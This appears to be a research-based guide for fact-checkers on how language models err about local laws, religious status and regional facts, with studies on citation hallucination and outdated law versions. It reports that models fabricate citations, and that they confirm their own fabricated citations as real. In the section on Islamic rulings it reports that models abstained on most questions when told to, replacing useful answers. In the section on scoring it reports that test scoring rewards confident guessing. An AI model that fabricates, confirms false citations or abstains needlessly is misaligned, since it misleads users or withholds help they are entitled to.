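In the ten repeated runs, the less often a model repeated its most frequent response word for word, the more often that response was wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. These figures compare groups of answers, so they don't show how well repetition predicts whether a single answer is wrong. The relationship was weaker for GPT-4o, at about −0.6. A checker can ask the same question several times and look more closely if the answer changes, but a stable answer still needs checking.

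Asking several models is not much safer than asking one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

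*Place Matters* covers only three large English-speaking cities, so it can't show how well models handle a small town's by-laws or questions in another language. The lawyers judged the cited law and its summary, but did not grade the advice beyond checking whether it addressed the question and whether the summary supported it. They found a problem on those two points in only 22 answers. An answer could pass all these checks and still leave out a more relevant law.

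### From minor courts to smaller jurisdictions

An earlier American study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), found that language models answered questions about well-known cases and more prominent jurisdictions more accurately than questions about obscure ones. It tested four models with more than 800,000 questions about 15,000 cases, 5,000 from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time, with abstentions counted as not wrong. Error rates also varied with the level of the court.

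The difference between courts may come partly from how hard the questions were. A Supreme Court citation shows which court decided the case, but a model asked to name a federal district court must choose from 94. The models also tended to answer "yes" whenever they were asked whether a case was real, so asking a model to confirm its own citation is no substitute for looking it up.

These models are now outdated, but models still struggled to recall American cases from memory in 2026. Chen (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on finding or completing citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not steadily decline. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving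 AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count partly reflects how many people use AI and how closely courts now look for errors, so it isn't evidence that models have become worse.

The Colombian study has the most detailed count of citations for smaller jurisdictions. It tested models without internet access, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On a sample of 350 questions, a judge model classified 5,140 citations of Colombian rules and rated 53.2% correct, 45.2% real but wrong for the claim, and 1.6% non-existent. The share of correct citations ranged from 23% for Nemotron 49B to 90% for GPT-5.4.

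GPT-5.4 judged the answers, including its own, but a human check suggests that bias does not explain its lead. A legal expert and two students reviewed a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of its decisions on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. GPT-5.4 also gave its own answers lower overall grades than the human team did. Some of the hardest questions depended on one exact fact, such as which judge decided a case or which article of a 2022 law on conciliation sets a particular requirement.

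In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested whether three free models could name the article that governs a given matter in Saudi Arabia's data protection law and in the EU's much better-known GDPR. In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B answered 94% to 100% of the GDPR questions correctly, and 7% to 40% of the Saudi ones. Usage limits cut the test from 720 planned answers to 372, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be an effect of the sample.

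Some Saudi deadlines, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach, appear only in the implementing regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law itself contained them, the models cited an article in six of nine answers. When a question had an answer in the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. If a cited article doesn't support the claim, it is therefore worth reading the nearby articles before marking the rule as false. The article number may also have been right before an amendment renumbered the law.

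The newest models do much better at citing laws that exist. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with results up to 13 November 2026. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940. But 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, did not exist. A checker should therefore always note which model gave the answer, because checking that a cited law exists is almost redundant for some models and essential for others.

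A model can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. Fable 5.1 scored 7.4 out of 10 from memory on the Thai bar examiners' grading scheme, the highest of any model. Even when the researchers supplied the sections the court had relied on, the leading companies' models reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers. For these models, a checker's time is best spent checking whether the provision supports the claim and fits the facts.

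The tests in Thailand and Colombia cover countries with tens of millions of inhabitants, and neither was designed to measure state or municipal rules. Every answer that cited the New South Wales tenancy act was wrong, but that finding comes from 2024 models, and none of these newer studies repeats the comparison between federal and state law.

### The right law in the wrong version

An answer can cite the right section and summarise it correctly but still be wrong because the events happened under an older version of the law. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age payment from the social security fund because the law then in force did not include siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model that applies today's text to her case will wrongly say that she was entitled to the money.

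Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. They then gave 13 open-weight models the current text of amended sections instead of the text the court had applied. Scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 where the amendment had changed the rule, but did not fall where it had changed only the wording. When a checker compares two versions of a law, whether the rule on the point in question has changed therefore matters more than the number of altered words.

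Models tend to apply the newer law even when a question is about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) calls this recency bias, a preference for newer text even when the older provision that applies is available. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) measured the effect on Chinese court cases. Nine model configurations were right on more than 70% of cases under new law and fewer than 25% of those under old law. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, was right on 41% of the old-law cases at its low reasoning setting and 33% at its highest, so more reasoning did not solve the problem.

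Published benchmarks rarely reveal such errors. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that the Thai team reviewed graded whether a model had used the right version of the law. A checker therefore has to find out when the events happened before opening the statute. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada publish their laws as they stood on past dates. Elsewhere, the checker may have to work backwards from the current text through each amending act.

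## Checking claims about the official status of religions

Whether a state recognises a religion is a legal question, so a checker again needs the current text of the law. Checking is harder here because "recognised" can mean that people may practise the religion freely, that its organisation appears on a register, that the state grants it privileges, or that officials can enter it on an identity card. Many religions have one or two of these and lack the rest, so a claim that a religion is recognised can be true in one sense and false in the sense the reader needs.

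### What "recognised" can mean

| Sense | What it gives | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of worship | People may believe and worship as they choose | The constitution and court rulings on it |
| Registration | The organisation can own property and sign contracts | The register of associations or religious communities |
| Recognition with privileges | Benefits such as religious lessons in state schools | The statute or decision that names the organisation |
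| Entry on identity papers | Officials can record the religion | The civil registration law and its current rules |
| Census category | A published count, with no legal standing | The census office's list of categories |

Austria distinguishes between registered and recognised religious groups. A recognised church or religious society is a corporation under public law and may teach religion in state schools. A registered confessional community, a status that dates from an act of 1998, has legal personality without those privileges. Calling such a community "recognised" is a status error, even if the word seems harmless in English. A model might also describe Germany's system by mistake, since the two countries share a language and much of their legal vocabulary.

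Austria also recognises individual religious organisations rather than whole faiths. The Islam Act of 2015 covers two bodies, one of them Alevi. "Austria recognises Islam" is therefore a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show the status of any particular Muslim association.

Lithuania gives religious communities three levels of official status. Its law on religious communities names nine as traditional, parliament can grant state recognition to others, and the rest can register. Romuva, which practises a revived form of the old Baltic religion, was already registered when parliament refused it state recognition in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in June 2021 that the refusal was discriminatory, but only the Lithuanian parliament can confer the status. An article about the vote or the judgment therefore can't establish Romuva's status in December 2026, so the checker needs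 parliament's later resolutions.

### One sentence about Indonesia

A short answer about religion in Indonesia can hide a lot, as in this sentence written for illustration: "Indonesia recognises only six religions, so followers of other faiths must register as members of one of them."

The checker should first decide which legal question each half of the sentence concerns. The second half is about identity papers, but the first could be about either freedom of worship or a ministry's services. Article 29 of the constitution guarantees freedom of worship according to each person's religion (*agama*) or belief (*kepercayaan*). However, the Ministry of Religious Affairs serves only Islam, Protestantism, Catholicism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Confucianism, as Deta explains in an essay on a London School of Economics blog. "Only six" is therefore about right for the ministry's services but wrong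 for freedom of worship.

The next step is to find the text the number comes from. The list of six is in the explanatory notes to a 1965 decree on blasphemy, and good secondary sources disagree about its effect. The Library of Congress (2017) treats the notes as official recognition of six religions, and Human Rights Watch (2017) writes that the decree protects only those six. According to Deta, the notes merely mention the six as the religions of most Indonesians, and the Constitutional Court has held that the decree "does not limit recognition and protection towards six religions". The court's reading takes precedence because the court has the power to interpret the constitution. An answer could therefore be over-general even if it repeats the Library of Congress almost word for word.

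Claims about identity papers can be checked against the civil administration law and the court's rulings on it. *Mahkamah Konstitusi*, a report from CRCS, a religious studies centre at Gadjah Mada University, says the law used to require people whose religion was "not yet recognised" to leave the religion column blank. Officials still had to serve them and record them in the population database. So even the old rule did not require anyone to register as a member of one of the six religions.

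On 7 November 2017 the court ruled that the word *agama* in the disputed articles is unconstitutional unless it includes *kepercayaan*. It called the two "different but equal" (The Jakarta Post, 2017). Followers of indigenous beliefs can now have an entry in the religion column of the identity card and the family card. The entry does not specify which belief they hold, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (Setkab). An answer stating that a Marapu follower's card must name Marapu, the indigenous religion of the island of Sumba, would therefore be wrong.

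An answer can easily overstate the ruling's scope. The ruling dealt with *kepercayaan*, so a checker who wants to know what a Jewish resident's card will show still has to read the current registration rules. It also did not create an entry for people without a religion. Two citizens who follow no religion or belief asked the court for recognition in civil records, and Antara's *MK tolak permohonan warga tidak beragama diakui dalam Adminduk* reports that the court refused. PWMU.CO's *Mahkamah Konstitusi Tegaskan WNI Harus Beragama* (2025) dates that decision to 3 January 2025 and summarises the court's reasoning that every citizen must have a religion or a belief in one God.

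### Checking the date

Indonesian case numbers often cause dating errors because they end in the year of filing. The 2017 ruling is number 97/PUU-XIV/2016, and the January 2025 decision is number 146/PUU-XXII/2024. Deta's essay dates the first ruling to 2017 in one passage and 2016 in another. If a model dates that ruling to 2016, the checker should mark the date as wrong but need not conclude that the model invented the case.

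Older descriptions can also name the wrong office. Deta places indigenous beliefs under a directorate of the Ministry of Education and Culture. That was right at the time, but culture has had its own ministry since October 2024. The same essay describes a new criminal code that mentions *kepercayaan* wherever it mentions *agama*. Parliament had passed the code when the essay appeared, but it took effect only in January 2026.

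A change in one area of law doesn't change the others. Under the marriage law, a marriage is valid if it follows the law of each partner's religion and belief. Couples of different religions have repeatedly asked the court to reinterpret this rule. VOI's *Again Rejected, the Constitutional Court Consistently Does Not Recognize Nikah Beda Agama* reports that another attempt failed on 2 February 2026. The headline uses the word "rejected", but the chief justice reportedly announced that the application "could not be accepted". In Indonesian procedure, this wording usually means the court did not rule on the merits. If an answer claims that the court upheld the marriage rule in 2026, the checker should read the decision itself.

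The Library of Congress cites a ministry figure of at least 12 million followers in 1,200 native faith groups, whereas Human Rights Watch refers to more than 240 native religions. These counts do not necessarily conflict, because one religion can have many organisations, but an answer that reports the 1,200 groups as 1,200 religions misstates the ministry figure.

### What an identity card can prove

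Even a correct account of the law may not describe what people's identity cards show. In its 2017 ruling, the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) summarises sworn statements from followers of several indigenous beliefs. Lambok Manurung, who follows the Batak religion Ugamo Malim, had an identity card with "belief" in the religion field and a family card with that field blank. Warjo, a follower of Sapta Darma, wrote that name on the application form in 2004 but received a card marked "Islam". Dewi Kanti, who follows Sunda Wiwitan, had a card with the religion field blank, but it was renewed with the entry "Islam". After an objection, the office printed another with the word *aliran*, roughly "sect".

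Some people chose a false entry because a blank one could make it harder to find work. One witness told the court that a hospital in Batam had turned down a petitioner's child for a job because of the dash in the religion column. Arnol Purba, one of the petitioners, had registered the whole family as Christian to make a living, according to The Jakarta Post. The second half of the composed sentence therefore fairly describes the pressure many people were under, although it was never an accurate statement of the law.

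The ruling did not end this everywhere. *Implementasi Putusan Mahkamah Konstitusi Nomor 97/PUU-XIV/2016 bagi Orang Lom* (2019), a study in the court's journal, found that the ruling could not be put into practice for the Orang Lom, an indigenous people of the Bangka Belitung islands. The causes included missing technical rules, a lack of public information and the software that officials used to record card data. The finding is now seven years old, so a checker has to ask the local registry and people in the community whether the problem persists.

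### Naming whose classification it is

The last step is to compare the legal category with the way the community describes itself. The two often differ, and scholars may use yet another term. Ugamo Malim falls under *kepercayaan* in Indonesian civil records. Scholars would usually class it as an indigenous religion, and Manurung called it the ancestral religion of the Batak people. An answer can report all of these correctly if it attributes each one:

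| Wording in an answer | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Ugamo Malim is not a religion" | Presents an administrative category as a fact about the faith | "Indonesian civil records class Ugamo Malim as a belief (*kepercayaan*)" |
| "Ugamo Malim is a recognised religion" | Doesn't explain what the state recognises | "Since 2017 followers can have 'belief' entered on their identity cards" |
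| "Followers are indigenous believers" | Mixes a scholarly term with a legal one | "Scholars class it as an indigenous religion; followers call it their ancestral religion" |

The same person can also fit several categories. Deta describes people who are registered under one of the six religions but practise an indigenous one, and others who practise one of the six in an indigenous way. Figures from the civil register therefore count entries on cards, and a model overgeneralizes if it presents them as the number of people who practise a religion. Deta also warns against treating "indigenous religion" as a fixed category, because people accept or reject the label for different reasons.

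A community's description of itself is good evidence of what it calls itself, but not enough to establish its legal status. If a group's website claims that the state recognises it, the checker still needs the statute or register entry. A missing entry doesn't show that a group is not religious, or that its worship is illegal, because many countries let people worship without registering.

### What the tests have measured

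No published study measures how often models get the legal status of a religion wrong. Four studies on the related subjects of religious doctrine, library classification and the history of writing give a checker some idea of what to look for, but none of their figures can be used as an error rate for claims about legal status.

#### Religious rulings

One of the four studies, *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), tests doctrine. Its question set, FiqhQA, covers the rulings of the four main Sunni schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The schools disagree on many points. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent, and the other two do not. The researchers took 120 questions from a standard encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked each one for every school in English and Arabic, which gave 960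 questions with reference answers. They tested six models without search and had GPT-4o judge the answers, including its own.

| Model | English: fully correct / partly correct / wrong | Arabic: fully correct / partly correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% / 38% / 17% | 28% / 53% / 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% / 44% / 16% | 26% / 51% / 23% |
| Fanar (9B) | 37% / 38% / 26% | 28% / 48% / 24% |

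All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, although the questions came from an Arabic source. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from answers that fell from fully to partly correct, and its share of wrong answers rose by only two percentage points. For Fanar, an Arabic and English model from Qatar, the share of wrong answers fell slightly. A correct answer could get only partial credit if it added relevant information that the question hadn't asked for. The apparent size of the language gap therefore depends on whether partly correct answers count as errors. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing schools and languages.

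GPT-4o did best on the Hanafi school, with 56% of its English answers fully correct, and worst on the Maliki school, with 37%. Atif and colleagues suggest that this is because more Hanafi material is available online. Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same gap, 50% against 34%, although they describe the other models as more consistent. The reference answers could also explain part of the gap. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so errors may remain in the references for the other schools.

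Atif and colleagues also tested the best three models on a tenth of the questions, telling them to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini then abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 1% wrong. Without the instruction, it had been at least partly right on 77% of the full Arabic set, so most of these abstentions probably replaced useful answers. The instruction had much less effect on Gemini in English, where it abstained on only 20% of the questions and about 40% of its replies were wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English and was wrong about 45% of the time.

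#### One school's rulings in other places

A much smaller test bears on whether models apply one school's rulings too widely. For *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, a blog post for the Berlin research centre ZMO, Holm put three questions in 2025 to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Usul.ai, a system that searches Islamic texts. One question was whether a Hanafi ruling automatically applies to Muslims worldwide, and all four correctly answered that it doesn't. However, Holm's prompt also included a request for a common over-generalisation about applying rulings across jurisdictions, which strongly hinted at the answer. A model that passes this test could still present a Hanafi rule as "the Islamic rule" when the user doesn't mention schools.

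The errors came on the other two questions. One was whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered yes under certain conditions and DeepSeek answered no, and both cited the same medieval legal work. Le Chat replied that it depends on national law. Holm gave this answer zero points because the question was about Islamic law, but a traveller who wants to avoid arrest would need to know the national law. A checker of legal status most needs to watch for confusion between a religious school's ruling and a state's law, which can differ on the same act.

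On the third question, ChatGPT was right that a well-known saying about seeking knowledge in China is not authentically attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, but it cited the wrong book. Usul.ai scored 8 out of 9 overall, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Le Chat 2. The ranking is weak evidence because the test had only three questions and one person scored the answers.

#### Invented subject categories

Language models can invent categories when they classify religious material. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes errors from Digital Maktaba, a project to build a digital library of Islamic texts around a collection in Palermo. When staff told ChatGPT that the collection was multilingual, it created subject categories such as "Sīrah in Persian" (*sīrah* is the biography of the Prophet). Like invented degree programmes, these categories were made up from real terms. Many libraries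 do sort books by language, but the categories have no basis in the Islamic bibliographic tradition that the catalogue was meant to follow.

In another task, a model had to choose a subject category from a fixed list for a passage that mentioned Abū Bakr, ʿUmar and ʿAlī, three leading figures of early Islam. It chose one for Christians living under Muslim rule. The category existed, but the model applied it to the wrong people. A checker should therefore test separately whether a category exists and whether the religion in question belongs to it.

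The project also configured a version of GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" when it lacked information, but the chatbot often speculated anyway. El Ganadi sorts these cases by type without giving the total number of answers, so they show which errors can occur but not how common they are. Several of the recorded interactions date from 2024.

#### Scripts and religion

The fourth study, Fukui's *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), put ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in early 2026. Judged against Fukui's own database, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. In 75 of these, the question was whether a script is "used for religion", and the models always answered yes where the database had no. That is about four times as many as the question's share of the test would predict. Fukui attributes this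 to training text that has a lot about the sacred uses of well-known scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic but little about the everyday uses of lesser-known ones, so the models treat unfamiliar scripts as sacred too.

Some of these 75 errors may be errors in the database. It classes the Mongolian and Manchu scripts as not religious because their use was not primarily religious, but the models were asked only whether the scripts are used for religion. Fukui concedes that a coder could justifiably answer yes for both, since scribes copied Buddhist texts in them. The other questions have similar problems. Answering that the Arabic script uses diacritics counts as an error, although vowel marks are a familiar part of printed Qurans. Without the religion question, 97 shared errors remain. In 62 of them the models attributed a feature that the database doesn't record, and in 35 they missed one that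 it does.

The dispute over the Mongolian script is as useful to a checker as the count, because it shows that "used for religion" and "primarily religious" are different claims. "Registered" and "recognised" differ in the same way. In either case, a checker can't use a reference answer about one claim to mark an answer about the other.

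## Why errors are more frequent for some places and languages

In the tests described so far, models made more errors about Sydney's laws than about those of Los Angeles, and more about Saudi data protection than about the EU's. Researchers have proposed four main causes. A fact may be too rare in the training text, scoring may reward models for guessing, the model may give an answer that is true of a larger place, or it may have learned the fact in a language other than the question's. The evidence is strongest for rarity in the training text, because researchers have changed a model's training text and measured the effect. Only correlations support the idea that errors are more frequent for countries with less wealth or web presence, and some of the data don't fit.

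### Facts that are rare in the training text

A model is less likely to get a fact right if few training documents contain it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this by counting the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

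The researchers tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. First, they looked at people who answered with the relevant text in front of them, and these people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Second, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which both versions answered poorly. This experiment is the best evidence that the number of documents affects accuracy rather than merely correlating with it.

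The documents have to contain the fact itself. For the rarest facts, accuracy was unrelated to how often the training text mentioned the subject alone or the answer alone. A famous university's late registration fee can therefore be as obscure as a small college's. A checker can decide where to look hardest by estimating how many web pages are likely to state the particular fact. A scarcity of documents stating the relevant facts could also explain why the Sydney answers in *Place Matters* were worse on state law than on federal law, but nobody has counted the documents.

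Kandpal and colleagues also compared five collections of training text and found that mostly the same facts were rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from different companies may therefore have many of the same gaps. This would help explain why the models tested on Colombian law so often made the same mistakes.

Preparing training text can make local facts even rarer. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) describes a Portuguese collection built from web pages. Removing near-identical pages cut the number of remaining pages by 40% on average, and one common set of quality rules would have excluded about 43% of the documents. Such rules check features like a page's length and share of punctuation marks. A page that is mostly a table of fees might fail them, although the paper doesn't test that.

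### The bound for facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that facts which appear only once in the training text lead to errors in calibrated models, even if the text contains no mistakes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text.

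Suppose that one training document in five states a fact found in no other document. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of new documents of the same kind would state facts missing from the training documents. A calibrated model assigns about a fifth of its total probability to such unseen statements. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly a fifth of what it generates will be false.

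The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

> error rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts stated in exactly one document, divided by n, and C measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact of the kind in question, and every stated fact is true.
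- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- The facts are arbitrary, so that no rule or pattern reveals an unseen one.
- All unseen statements are equally plausible.

Suppose a collection of documents covers 1,000 facts about degree programmes, of which 200 appear in one document each and the other 800 in ten each. M is a share of documents, not of facts, so it is 200 out of 8,200, or 2.4%, and the formula does not imply that the model will get at least 20% of the facts wrong. M would be 20% if there were only 1,000 documents, but the last term of the formula would then cancel it out. The bound gives a meaningful minimum error rate only for much larger collections, as the table shows for a perfectly calibrated model and a million possible false statements for every true fact.

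| Documents (n) | Facts stated once | M | 7 ÷ √n | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | 200 | 2.4% | 7.7% | None |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 22.1% | None |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 0.7% | About 19% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes the same result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model is expected to get at least 20% of them wrong. This is correct only if the 20% is a share of the training examples.

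Real programme facts break some of the assumptions. Fees change, and they aren't arbitrary. Iceland's public universities all set their fees under the same legal limit, so one university's fee is a good clue to another's. The bound also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A fee has many, but a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a programme is taught in English, has only one, and for such facts the bound guarantees nothing. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to turn up, the bound also guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

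The bound also applies to a model just after its first stage of training, when it generates text without being asked a question. Companies then train models further, which usually reduces errors and makes the models less calibrated, so the formula can't give an error rate for ChatGPT. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data or follow from a rule. If a model gets one of these facts wrong, the cause is probably something else, such as an outdated page.

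In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data to test the effect on errors. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Four small language models that they trained on invented biographies also made more errors when more of the facts appeared only once.

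They then tried to reduce the errors by repeating a few training examples. In T5-Small, the smallest of the four language models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements in free text by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements. Where the method worked, the model had only become more likely to state facts it had learned well. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, so the method doesn't help a student who asks about a particular fee.

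### Scoring that rewards a guess

Gaps in the training text would cause fewer errors if models declined to answer whenever they lacked a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that they guess instead because most tests reward guessing, and developers train models to do well on those tests.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a university's fee has a probability p of being right, the expected score is p for guessing and zero for abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

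A penalty for wrong answers changes this. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so abstaining is better whenever confidence is below the threshold. A wrong answer loses one point with a threshold of 50% and nine points with a threshold of 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of two points for 75%, but its formula gives three.) If the guess at the fee has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.3 under the usual scoring and −0.4 with a penalty of one point.

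The paper reviewed ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing a false claim.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave 20 models multiple-choice questions about places and roads in cities, then repeated the test with "Cannot Determine" added as an option. Models that seldom chose it, such as Llama 3.1 70B, rose in the ranking, and those that chose it often generally fell. A developer who wanted a higher rank would therefore have a reason to train the model to abstain less.

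The paper shows mathematically that the scoring rewards guessing. This is plausibly why today's models guess so often, but the paper doesn't test that by training the same model under both kinds of scoring. The incentive to guess is the same for every place, but it leads to more errors about lower-resource places because facts about them are rarer and guesses are more often wrong.

### Answers that belong to a larger place

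A model that learned the local rule can still make a transfer error, such as the 21-day deadline in the Sydney example, if nothing in the question indicates the place. A model that never learned the local rule can make the same error because a better-known rule is the most likely continuation. Naming the place in the question should help in the first case but not in the second.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied the first case in *MAPLE*, using a test they built called LocalNewsQA. It has 18,700 multiple-choice questions in English about 17 countries, including the United States, Jamaica, Ghana, Sri Lanka and Ireland, on topics that include government, education and public holidays. Of these, 17,000 are explicit questions, which name the country. The other 1,700 are ambiguous, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", and the country appears only in a header above the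 question. Each ambiguous question has a different correct option for a second country. For example, one asks what a province calls its two years of kindergarten, and the answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States.

GPT-5.4 drafted the questions, and software checked them against web sources. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100. They accepted all 50 explicit questions and 46 of the 50 ambiguous ones. They rejected most of the other four because the answer didn't clearly differ between the two countries.

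The researchers trained pairs of models on the same news articles. One model in each pair was trained on articles with a header giving the web address, country and continent, and the other on the articles without the header. The models were then tested on ambiguous questions, which had different correct answers in two countries. The main measure was the switch rate, the share of these questions on which the model favoured the locally correct answer for both countries. In all the results below, the header named the country.

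| Model size | Trained without place labels | Trained with place labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Place labels in the training text helped by only two or three percentage points. Larger models benefited more from a header naming the country, but even the better 3-billion-parameter model failed to switch its answer between countries on three quarters of the questions. The header raised the switch rate of 20 other small open models from zero to between 2% and 25%. The rate without a header is zero by design, because the model gets the same prompt for both countries.

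The researchers also found that, at 3 billion parameters, combining labels in training with a header in the prompt raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ambiguous questions and 2.1 points on explicit ones. This fits the idea that the labels mainly help a model choose between facts it has already learned. They can't supply missing facts. When the researchers left one continent out of the training text, the models became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

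Most of the benefit came from the web address alone, which often shows the country. About 35% of the addresses ended in a country code, such as ".lk" for Sri Lanka. Developers who strip addresses from their training text therefore remove a clue to where each fact applies.

The researchers trained each version of these small models once, and only on English-language news, so the size of the effect in a current commercial model is unknown. The switch rate also doesn't show which country's answer a model falls back on. The paper suggests that the answer comes from a globally dominant country, but the experiment doesn't establish that models wrongly apply facts about larger places to smaller ones.

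To use the same idea without training anything, a checker can ask the question once about the place of interest and once about a larger neighbour with a different rule. If the model gives the neighbour's rule both times, naming the place was not enough to get the local rule, and the model may never have learned it.

### Facts learned in another language

A model can get a question wrong in a lower-resource language because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact in English and can't produce it in the other language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varied the country and the language separately to tell these two causes apart. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United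 Kingdom and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and compared the answers with official statistics.

The table shows the average share of correct answers for English and for Yorùbá, the language with the worst results.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

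The country makes the larger difference in English, where the models' accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on the Nigerian questions. For this kind of fact, switching to English doesn't make up for missing local knowledge.

The British and American columns instead show whether models can recall a fact learned in one language when asked in another. Models lost 22 to 24 points when the researchers asked about these countries in Yorùbá. They had evidently learned many of the facts but could not produce them when asked in that language. Afolabi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 10,000 country-related facts in 13 languages, in which models recalled a fact in one language and failed on it in another.

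The researchers tested whether the models had trouble writing in the local languages by asking the Nigerian questions in those languages but requesting answers in English. The average score changed by less than 2 points in every language, so writing in Yorùbá, for example, is not the main obstacle. But the models got almost twice as many of the same questions right when the whole exchange was in English, so the researchers go too far in concluding that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact. The model may instead have trouble understanding the question or connecting it to what it learned in English.

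Asking in the local language did not help on average, even for questions about the country where people speak it. Yorùbá questions about Nigeria had the lowest score of all. GPT-5.6 answered 31 questions correctly in Igbo and 28 in English, but that difference could easily be chance. The test on Islamic rulings showed the same pattern for Arabic. A checker who can choose the language should normally start with English, then ask again in the local language and look closely at any claim that changes.

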